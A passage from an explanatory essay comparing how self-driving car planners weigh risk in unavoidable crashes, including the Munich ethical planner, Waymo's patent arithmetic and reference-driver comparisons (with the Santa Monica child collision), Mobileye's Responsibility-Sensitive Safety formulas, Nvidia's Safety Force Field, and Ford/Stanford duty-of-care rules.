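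Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the comparison used the hundred highest risks. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other people's risk was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for vulnerable road users. These road users still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

In the simulated crashes, harm broadly followed the pattern of estimated risks, but total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The paper attributes this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. That may be right, but the clearest benefit to people outside the car then rests on the planner's own risk estimates, which it was minimising.

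Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. Other people may be in more danger than the car's predictions suggest, for example because the car is in their blind spot. This criticism is sound, because the Munich software predicts what the cyclist will do but doesn't model how well the cyclist can predict the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the planner doesn't account for how a collision can hurt one side more than the other. That seems mistaken, since the mass formula gives the cyclist a far larger change of speed than the car.

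Their alternative estimates each risk twice, once from the car's side and once from the other road user's, and minimises the average. They tested it in 683 simulated scenes at junctions, merges and on a motorway, against a version that estimated risk only from the car's side. The car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a T-junction, for instance, the car waited for another vehicle to pass, while the other version turned in front of it. When others could predict the car's movements well, the car merged into a narrower gap.

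These figures show that a car can reduce the risk to others while adding fairly little to its own, but they don't come from a direct comparison with the Munich planner. The researchers had to set the other road users' uncertainty about the car by hand, because models of what other people can see and expect are still at an early stage. As in Munich, the other vehicles did not react.

Neither study settles how much each principle should count. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted society to agree on the weights and the maximum risk but also to leave room for individual choice, which would bring back the problems of the ethical knob. When the Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous driving* (2023) announced the work, the planner had run only in simulation, and the next step was to test it on the road in a research car called EDGAR. The code is free to use, but no carmaker or robotaxi firm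 is publicly known to have put it in its vehicles.

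## Google and Waymo: weighing collisions and comparing with an attentive driver

In May 2012, ten years before the Munich paper, Google applied for a patent on a risk calculation much like the Munich planner's. Its self-driving project later became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and now carries paying passengers in driverless cars. The patent put a number on each kind of collision, but Waymo now mostly publishes assessments of whether an attentive human would have done any better in the same emergency. Passing that test doesn't require Waymo to disclose how its software weighs one person's safety against another's.

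### A patent for changing lanes

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014) describes a car stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car would have a better view of the light from the lane to its left, but moving there carries some risk, so the software has to decide whether the view is worth the risk.

Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. The car has a 60% chance of reading it correctly from where it stands and a 90% chance from the other lane, so the move gains 30 points. To find the cost, the software multiplies each bad event's "risk magnitude" by its probability and adds up the results, as in Goodall's cost function:

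| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
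| Total | | | 8 |

The move scores 30 − 8 = 22. Teller and Lombrozo set the threshold at 10 in this example, so the car changes lanes. But if the car needs to turn right at the light, the move would interfere with the turn, which adds a penalty of 50. The score drops to −28, and the car stays behind the truck.

In the table, hitting one pedestrian is as bad as missing 2,000 turns. The penalty for the missed turn is still fifty times the penalty for the pedestrian, because the missed turn is certain and the chance of hitting a pedestrian is one in 100,000. Teller and Lombrozo also suggest counting a passenger's annoyance as a bad event, and giving a crash with a police car or ambulance a higher magnitude than a crash with another vehicle.

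No car is known to have used these numbers. Teller and Lombrozo write that the details of their example "are provided for illustrative purposes", and road.cc, citing Autonews, reported that Google was using the figures only to demonstrate the method. Firms also patent many things they never build. The US patent office granted Waymo a later patent with the same title and inventors in August 2022, which suggests that the company still thought the idea worth protecting, but not that its cars use it. The example is also about whether to change lanes in a queue, where every risk is tiny, not about a crash that has already begun.

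Still, the method is easy to apply to the cyclist. The probabilities below are the invented ones from the first example. Two magnitudes come from the patent, though its inventors never proposed them for this purpose. Hitting the cyclist has a magnitude of 100,000, the same as hitting a pedestrian, and a head-on crash has a magnitude of 20,000.

Brake: 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000

Swerve: (0.6 × 20,000) + (0.2 × 100,000) = 32,000

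The car swerves into the oncoming lane. The formula rates every collision with a person at 100,000, even though a car that brakes hits the cyclist at 23 km/h and a car that swerves has hardly slowed down. If an engineer rates the slow collision at 30,000 and changes nothing else, braking scores 27,000 and the car stays in its lane. With a rating of 40,000, braking scores 36,000 and the car swerves again. Neither rating is obviously wrong, but an oncoming driver's safety depends on which one the engineer picks.

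### People first, then vehicles, then objects

Ranking what a car should avoid hitting removes the need to decide how much of one kind of harm equals another. Accounts of Google's early cars often credit such a ranking to Chris Urmson, who led the project until 2016. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports secondhand that the car's first priority is to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, followed by other vehicles and then fixed objects.

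If there is a wall on the left, the choice under this ranking is easy, and the car hits the wall. An oncoming car on the left makes the result more worrying. Read strictly, the ranking has the car swerve whenever this makes hitting the cyclist even slightly less likely, however fast the oncoming car is travelling. The ranking is based on what the car hits, regardless of who is inside, so a bus with thirty people on board ranks below one cyclist, and the car's own passenger doesn't appear at all. Google's engineers probably never applied it so literally. It makes more sense as a rough description of where the software takes the most care, but that leaves open what the car does when protecting one person endangers another.

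LexBlog uses the ranking to argue that nobody will ever program a car to kill, because people learn that a crash was fatal only after it has happened. It says the software can only work out "what is the least dangerous thing I can do". The software can't know who will die, but it can use probabilities to trade one person's risk against another's, as the patent's arithmetic shows.

Waymo has said more about animals. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) quotes David Margines, the company's director of product management, on how its cars treat them. Margines said that with large animals such as deer, the priority is "reducing injury-causing potential" for people, and the car tries to avoid the animal. With chipmunks and birds, the software takes into account that braking or swerving can be dangerous. The car may therefore run over a squirrel if braking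 would risk a crash with the vehicle behind.

Most people would accept that, and it agrees with the German Ethics Commission's rule that human life comes before animals. The philosopher Peter Singer did not fully accept it. He told Berk that the aim should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman, and worried that programmers would favour people and their pets. Berk also wondered about foxes, porcupines and animals that might be somebody's pet, which Margines's published answers don't cover.

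A rule that puts people first works only if the car can identify what is ahead, and it has to decide whether to brake for a small, distant shape in poor light. Singer pointed out that biased training data and cameras make some systems less reliable at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians. Even though nobody ranked them lower, the rule gives people less protection if the software is slower to recognise them.

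David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth, arguing that in theory a self-driving car should never get into a situation where it can't prevent the crash. The French motoring site Caradisiac reported his view in August 2026 under the headline *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die"). Caradisiac expressed doubt about the claim in its summary, adding "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

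The scepticism is fair, since Goodall's car was trapped in the queue at a red light because it obeyed the law. Twohig's claim is much stronger in the cyclist's case, where a car approaching at 11.6 m/s would have stopped in time. But a car that always drove slowly enough to stop for anyone who might step out would hardly move in a city, so its maker has to accept some chance of an unavoidable crash. One of Waymo's own cars had hit a child seven months before Twohig spoke.

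### A driver who is always watching

Waymo prefers to compare what its software does with what a person would have done. In an early example from 2018, a Waymo test driver took over from the software on a main road in Mountain View, California. A car on the left was moving towards his lane, so he steered quickly into the lane on the right and hit a motorcyclist who had just moved over to pass him. Waymo reported in *The very human challenge of safe driving* that when it replayed the scene in simulation with its software in control, the car slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. The usual argument for braking in lane is that swerving can move the danger from the driver to somebody he hasn't seen, as it did here.

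A comparison with one unlucky driver doesn't prove much. In 2022 Waymo introduced a standard reference driver, described in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), which models how a competent and attentive human would have reacted. The company calls it NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, meaning one who is never drunk or tired and never looks at a phone.

To use the model, Waymo's engineers reconstruct a dangerous situation in simulation and put the reference driver in the vehicle that has to respond. They look for the moment when something would surprise an attentive person, such as a cyclist by the kerb turning into the lane. Response time is measured from that moment, as The Robot Report explains, and it varies because people react differently as different situations unfold. Once the response time has passed, another part of the model supplies the evasive manoeuvre.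 The engineers run the same scene with Waymo's software in the vehicle and compare whether there was a collision in each case and, if so, how severe it was.

Suppose an attentive human would need 0.8 s to start braking for the cyclist, against the car's 0.3 s. The figure is invented. The human covers 10.4 m before braking and has 1.6 m left:

v² = 13² − (2 × 8 × 1.6) = 143.4, and v ≈ 12 m/s

The human driver hits the cyclist at 43 km/h and the self-driving car hits them at 23 km/h, so the car easily passes the test. The lower impact speed benefits the cyclist, regardless of anyone's view about the value of lives.

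If the car swerves, a comparison of total injuries can hide the fact that someone is worse off than they would have been with a human driver. In the table for the Munich planner, braking in lane gave the cyclist a 27% risk of serious injury, while swerving gave the cyclist, the oncoming driver and the passenger 12% each. Suppose a human driver would brake later and give the cyclist a 50% risk. In a hundred such emergencies, the human would cause 50 serious injuries on average, the swerving car 36 and the braking car 27. The swerving car causes fewer injuries than the human, but it exposes the oncoming driver to a 12% risk of serious injury when the human would have put that driver in no danger.

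Waymo could deal with this by comparing the risk to each person separately, since a simulation already includes who hits whom and at what speed. A car would then have to do at least as well as the attentive driver for everyone in the scene, or its maker would have to explain why it didn't. This is stricter than requiring a lower total risk, and may be too strict, because it would forbid a car from bruising one person to save another's life if a human would have reacted too slowly to do the same.

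### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Waymo's best-known use of the reference driver is a study of old crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where it ran some of its first driverless cars. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) give the latest account in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had over a ten-year period in the area where Waymo's cars operate. They then replaced the responding vehicle, the one that had to react to somebody else's dangerous move, first with Waymo's software and then with NIEON.

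| 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five more of the collisions less severe and failed to improve one. It is a demanding standard, since this imaginary driver would have prevented most of these deaths, and Scanlon and colleagues note that no human driver is so consistently attentive. Waymo's software did better than NIEON in every simulated event and left 7% of the original serious injury risk, compared with 16% for NIEON.

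There were only sixteen cases, though, and the software prevented only two more collisions than the NIEON model did. The cases also all come from fatal crashes, so any alert driver will look good compared with the drivers who were actually involved. This doesn't distort the comparison between the software and NIEON, because both were tested on the same scenes.

The four collisions that Waymo's software did not prevent are the most interesting, because its choices in them could affect only who got hurt and how badly. The 93% figure is a total, so it doesn't show how the remaining risk was divided between the people in the responding car and everyone else.

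Scanlon and colleagues also separate two ways of preventing a crash. A driver can avoid a conflict, for instance by slowing down before a blind corner, or react well once it has begun. Their study measures only the second, which is a sensible way to isolate reflexes but leaves out the approach speed that Himmelreich asked about.

### The record after 270 million miles

Results from real roads include both kinds of prevention. On 24 September 2026 Waymo published figures for more than 270 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

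Waymo estimates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. The numbers for serious crashes are much smaller. In its figures up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer than expected, a drop of 94%, which implies about 3 instead of 50. A few more serious crashes would change that percentage noticeably, but the total would still be far below the expected 50.

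These are the company's own calculations, as the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin points out in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), though he adds that analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions. He thinks people hold self-driving cars to an unfair standard. Nearly every driver believes they are better than average, so people compare the cars with a flattering picture of themselves, while about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers.

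This comparison uses the average human crash rate, regardless of who was at fault. Because that average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, it is an easier standard to meet than NIEON. It is also more useful to a city deciding whether to allow the cars, because they would replace the drivers already on its roads.

In 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) took her answer as a sign that she was willing to give up some lives to save others. The site asked why anyone should accept that trade instead of building a future in which nobody dies on the road. This is a good argument for safer streets but a weaker one against robotaxis, since a city can have both, and a ban on robotaxis would leave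 people with human drivers in the meantime.

The breakdown by road user is more useful for judging who bears the risk, because a fall in total deaths can hide a rise among cyclists, as in the invented city where cars always steered towards the smaller group. Waymo's figures show no such pattern. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all had large safety gains, although not equal ones.

Even so, figures like these can't show how a planner behaves in an unavoidable crash, which requires looking at individual crashes. The figures combine crashes the car avoided with crashes it made milder, and unavoidable ones are presumably a small share. If software braked early in ninety-nine emergencies and shifted the danger onto a bystander in the hundredth, the totals would barely change.

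### A child behind a Suburban

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash using video from the school and the car. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is a tall SUV.

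The car was doing 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked and hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost at once, still in its lane. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said early information indicated she had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* found in federal records that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

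Waymo gave its side within days in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

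The claim is plausible, because if the human and the software both brake at 8 m/s², as in the cyclist example, starting about a quarter of a second sooner accounts for the whole difference. But Waymo's post gives only the final speeds, not the response time or braking that the model assumed, so readers can't check the 14 mph figure. Waymo was also using its own model of a human driver to defend its own car.

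A bigger limitation is that the comparison starts with both drivers doing 17 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a stretch where the limit was 15 mph. Braking distance again depends on the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. In miles per hour, slowing from 17 to 6 gives 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 gives 15² = 225. A car approaching at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before it reached the girl, if it had the same brakes and first detected her at the same point.

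This calculation is rough because she was moving too, but if anything her movement strengthens it. She came from the car's left and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path, and a slower car would have given her more time to get clear. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds every 100 m, and this car had no passenger to delay.

This doesn't mean the car drove badly. It was well under the posted limit, and many attentive people would have driven past that queue at the same speed or faster. But the girl bore almost all the physical risk of that choice of speed, and the comparison with a human driver takes the speed as given.

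The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can seek recalls, is looking at this. Its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), opened on 28 January and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, with children and other vulnerable road users around. It is also examining what the car did after the impact and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limits, so a car could brake faster than any human and still fail on these points.

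Waymo has since built a reference driver, called ReD, that might help answer those questions. Waymo (2026) introduced it in June, after *Nature Communications* published the underlying research with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also simulates how a careful driver keeps updating predictions of what other people will do, handles uncertainty, and chooses to brake, swerve or do both. It can model a driver who sees a risk coming and avoids the conflict altogether, for example by slowing down beside a line of stopped cars outside a school because a child could be getting out of one.

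Because ReD can choose between braking and swerving, whoever sets it up has to decide how much danger a careful person would impose on an oncoming driver to spare a cyclist. The comparison with a human seemed to avoid that question. Waymo helped set this standard for its own cars, which is also a reason for outsiders to test it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an early version of the research, discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company paid for part of Delft's work. Waymo has released the research code under a licence that permits non-commercial use, so academics can run the model on crashes they choose. The company is not known to have published a ReD simulation of the Santa Monica crash.

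The NTSB said in its preliminary report on 3 March that it was still investigating every aspect of the crash and intended to issue safety recommendations. By early December 2026 neither agency was known to have reached a conclusion. In November NHTSA separately opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over safety violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

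## Mobileye: a formula for the car's share of responsibility

Waymo's reference driver is a simulation that engineers run after a crash. Mobileye, a Jerusalem firm that supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, wanted a standard that a car could apply continuously while driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It expresses the duty of care as formulas for how much room a car must leave and what it must do when it has too little. A car that obeys them should never cause a crash. But many unavoidable crashes begin with somebody else's mistake, and in those the formulas require much less of the car.

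Part of the case for RSS is statistical. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start over after every software change. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that. But Mobileye chose the thousandfold target itself, and a city can decide whether robotaxis are safer than people with far less evidence.

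Mobileye also had a commercial reason for the formula. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, argued in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that crashes involving self-driving cars are inevitable and that suppliers and carmakers, not passengers, will be liable for them, so these companies need an agreed definition of blame. His co-author Shai Shalev-Shwartz also argued for a formula in Kabir's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution* (2019), saying that a trained network is right only on average and that people can't inspect its reasoning as they can a formula.

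### Five rules and a proper response

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would accept: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way if someone fails to give it, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

RSS makes these rules precise with formulas. For each pair of road users, it defines a safe distance along the road and a safe distance to the side. A situation is dangerous only when the two are closer than the safe distance in both directions, so two cars can drive side by side, or close behind one another in different lanes. Once a situation becomes dangerous, each road user must make a "proper response", which depends on how the danger arose. If a car has come too close to the one in front, it must brake. If it has drifted towards a neighbour, it must stop drifting. A road user who doesn't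 make the proper response is responsible for any crash that follows.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. Suppose two cars start at a safe distance. When the distance first becomes unsafe, both respond properly, and the safe distance is by definition long enough for that response to work. They either regain a safe distance or stop without touching, and the same argument then applies again. The car can consider each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, because no proper response requires it to speed up. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for cars following one another, using a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof.

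The proof assumes that everyone follows the rules, so it guarantees nothing when the cyclist breaks them by riding out 12 m ahead of the car.

### The safe following distance

The formula for following another car comes from imagining the worst that could reasonably happen. The leading car brakes as hard as it can. The car behind is speeding up at that moment, takes some time to respond, and then brakes only gently. The safe distance is whatever gap would still leave them just short of touching:

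d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the leading car, and ρ is the response time. The car behind might accelerate at up to a during the response time, and then brakes at b or harder. The leading car brakes at B or less.

The first term is the distance the car behind would cover during the response time at a steady speed. The second is the extra distance it covers by accelerating during that time. The third is the distance it then needs to stop from its new speed, v + a·ρ. The last term is the leading car's stopping distance, which is subtracted because that car also moves forward before it stops. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

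Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, the car behind might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the leading car will brake at no more than 8 m/s²:

d = (20 × 0.5) + (½ × 3 × 0.5²) + 21.5² / 8 − 20² / 16

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

That is close to the two-second gap that learner drivers are taught to leave, which is 40 m at this speed. Most of the distance comes from assuming that the leading car brakes twice as hard as the one behind.

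### Who chooses the numbers

The proof holds whatever values go into the formula, but the values determine how the car drives. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time. The last column assumes a lane full of cars, each 4.5 m long, driving at 20 m/s and keeping exactly the safe distance.

| Change to the example | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 m | 1,510 |
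| Response time of 1 s | 63 m | 1,070 |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m | 2,540 |
| Leading car brakes at 6 m/s² or less | 35 m | 1,830 |
| Leading car can stop instantly | 68 m | 990 |

A firm that wants its cars to keep up with traffic has good reason to choose the shorter distances, but they are riskier. If the firm commits its cars to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the driver behind has less time to react, and the car may be unable to brake that hard on a wet road.

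The assumption about the leading car also affects who is blamed for a crash. Suppose a firm assumes that leading cars never brake harder than 6 m/s², so its car follows at 35 m. A child runs out and the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case the formula allows for, the firm's car hits the car in front at 8.2 m/s (29 km/h). Under RSS the driver in front is responsible, because they braked harder than the firm assumed. Few people would agree, and the driver in front never consented to the 6 m/s² limit.

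Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a car that assumed the worst about everyone couldn't drive normally. They want regulation to set the formula's values, with different ones for robots and people, and for wet or icy roads. That seems right, since the values determine how much risk people must accept so that traffic can flow. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the similar point that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

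### Avoiding a crash that someone else causes

The fifth rule covers other people's mistakes. If another road user fails to respond properly, the car predicts what will happen if they carry on as they are. It then looks for a manoeuvre that would avoid the collision and end the danger while still meeting its obligations to everyone else nearby. If one exists, the car must make it.

Under Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, when an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must veer into the next lane if that wouldn't cause a different crash. If a cyclist appeared ahead, the lane to the cyclist's left were empty and the car had room to get past, it would have to swerve. The car may break traffic law to do so. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) gives the example of crossing a solid line to escape a collision.

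With an oncoming car in that lane, the swerve is forbidden. Braking won't prevent the collision either, because the car needs 14.5 m to stop even without the formula's allowance for acceleration. So it stays in its lane and hits the cyclist. If cars have priority on this street and the cyclist had been waiting in plain view at the kerb, the car isn't responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude the same about a car that hits a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is already too close.

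RSS is less clear about how hard the car has to brake. Read literally, the 2017 paper doesn't require it to brake at all. A car with priority may drive normally when someone without priority enters its path too late, and the duty to evade applies only if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision altogether. Mobileye can hardly have intended this. Even where RSS requires braking, it sets only a minimum. Braking at 4 m/s², as in the following example, the car would hit the cyclist at 10.2 m/s (37 km/h), compared with 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) if it braked fully.

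The result changes if the cyclist comes out from behind a parked van. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* sets two conditions for a car not to be responsible when it hits someone who was hidden. The car must not accelerate when the person appears, and must then brake until it stops or hits them. Its average speed from when the person appears until the collision must also be lower than the person's. In the running example, the car covers 12 m in about 1.1 s, an average of 10.5 m/s. A cyclist crossing at 4 m/s is slower, so the car is at fault.

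The Waymo car in Santa Monica would probably fail this test too. It slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, so it averaged about 11 mph (18 km/h) or more, while the child in Mobileye's example runs into the road at 10 km/h. Unlike Waymo's comparison with a human driver, the test also covers the approach speed, so a firm that wanted to pass it would have to make its cars slow down near parked cars. Mobileye didn't require cars to prevent every such crash, which it calculated would mean passing a row of parked cars at less than 1 m/s, slower than walking. The 2017 paper is more lenient and lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't run out, so the firm's documents set different rules for one of the most common ways for a child to be hit.

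### When a crash is certain

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, objected in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that RSS doesn't explicitly deal with unavoidable collisions. The car "would nevertheless behave in some way", he said, whether or not anyone had designed that behaviour. Gerdes has worked with Ford on rival principles based on a duty of care to every road user.

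Shashua had said in 2017 that Mobileye's RSS does not let a car replace one accident with another that seems less severe, because judgements of severity are subjective and the software may miss something important, "such as a baby in the back seat". If society wanted to allow this, Mobileye could add a principle of "blame transitivity", which would make whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it.

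This does answer the question about the oncoming driver. The car stays in its lane, even if someone's severity scores favour swerving, and a driver who is following the rules doesn't suffer for the cyclist's mistake. Blame transitivity wouldn't improve on that, because it would make the cyclist responsible for the oncoming driver's injuries but the car would still have to compare severities to decide whether to swerve.

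Shashua's argument is weaker when there is a wall on the left instead, because hitting a wall wouldn't hurt anyone outside the car. If hitting the wall counts as another accident, his rule has the car hit the cyclist even when the wall would only bruise its passenger. The mathematics may not require this, since it restricts evasive manoeuvres according to the car's duties to other road users, which don't include walls. Mobileye's analysis of American crash types leaves out collisions with stationary objects.

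RSS also doesn't determine which of two people in the same lane the car hits. Suppose two cyclists ride out together and the car can steer slightly towards either. Neither option avoids a crash, so the duty to evade doesn't apply, and which way the car steers will depend on some other part of the software.

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall argues that a car should protect people who are at fault as well as its own occupants. Shashua denied that RSS exists to shield manufacturers from liability and pointed out that good driving means avoiding accidents, not just blame. The fifth rule supports him, because it requires the car to try to save even a reckless cyclist. But when the attempt can't succeed, the firm is "not responsible" under RSS at either 23 km/h or 37 km/h, although the cyclist's chances are much worse at the higher speed.

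*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind Gerdes's remarks, also criticizes RSS for not specifically considering conflicts between the traffic code and avoiding harm. That seems too harsh, because Shashua had explicitly allowed a car to cross a solid line.

### Nvidia's alternative

The chipmaker Nvidia published a similar model, the Safety Force Field, in March 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a safety procedure, which for a car usually means braking firmly and following the lane. Each road user "claims" the space it might occupy at each moment while carrying out that procedure. If two claims overlap, both parties must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as their safety procedures would. This applies regardless of who had priority, because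 Nvidia handles right of way in a separate layer of software. The cyclist gets a clearer promise than under RSS, because the car must always brake, even when a collision is inevitable and someone else caused it. One of the suggested measures of overlap also rises with impact speed, so reducing it tends to make the crash milder. The car may swerve if that helps, but the model doesn't rely on swerving, which can endanger other people. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) called the model a close replica of RSS and complained that Nvidia hadn't properly specified the safety procedure. The two models do share most of their ideas, but they differ in that Nvidia's makes the duty to brake unconditional.

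### The standard and the products

Mobileye hoped the whole industry would adopt RSS, but the standard that emerged was about assumptions. IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards, set up a working group with a chairman from Intel, Mobileye's parent company, and a vice chair from Waymo. According to the group's slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), the group drew on RSS, the Safety Force Field and a system of ranked rules. It considered, among other questions, how fast a car should assume a hidden pedestrian might be moving.

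The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, sets the minimum assumptions a car's safety model must make about what other road users might reasonably do. A firm can meet it with RSS or another model, and an IEEE white paper (2023) explains how several models use the assumptions. IEEE published a guide to applying them in 2024 and an amendment to the standard in 2025. The guide covers methods for finding suitable values, which suggests that the standard left much of that work undone. A firm could therefore comply and still have wide discretion over the numbers in the table above.

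Mobileye has used RSS more widely than the standard requires. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts it to cars with human drivers, as a system that brakes early to prevent dangerous situations. *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) still presents the model as the foundation of Mobileye's approach to self-driving. In March 2026, according to Mobileye (2026), the German certification company TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for driverless cars. The recommendation endorses how the company manages safety and doesn't settle what a car should do about the cyclist.

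Mobileye has so far mostly supplied technology to others, but it plans to open its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Mobileye, 2026). In Germany, its system accounts for more than 60% of the valid permits for testing self-driving cars, by Mobileye's reading of official data (2026). When those cars enter regular service, they will have to comply with Germany's rule that protecting human life comes first. Hitting a cyclist to avoid a low-speed collision with a wall would be hard to reconcile with that rule, and Mobileye is not known to have said publicly which its cars would hit.

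## Ford and Stanford: a duty of care to every road user

Mobileye wrote its own definition of responsibility, but engineers at Ford and Stanford University argued that American law already had one. Chris Gerdes of Stanford told Stanford HAI that their project began with a Ford policy, "Always follow the law". He and his Ford colleagues wanted to know whether the policy applied to self-driving cars and when, if ever, such a car could rightly break a traffic rule. In 2022 D'Amato and colleagues published their answer, which was that a car may break a rule to prevent a collision, but not if that endangers somebody else.

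### What the law asks of a driver

D'Amato and colleagues treat driving as a social contract, in which road users accept some risk and can expect certain behaviour from each other. The traffic code covers part of this contract, such as staying in lane and driving at a reasonable speed. Courts fill in much of the rest. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. Under California's jury instructions, ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking.

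The law also has a necessity defence, under which someone admits to breaking a law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's standard jury instructions set six conditions for the defence. The defendant must reasonably have believed there was an emergency and must not have caused it intentionally. The emergency must have threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else, and the harm must have been real and imminent. The defendant must have had no other reasonable way out and must have broken the law to escape the emergency. Finally, the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused.

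From this material D'Amato and colleagues derive three ranked rules:

1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. The car actively avoids harm. It may set aside a traffic rule if that is the only way to deal with an imminent collision.
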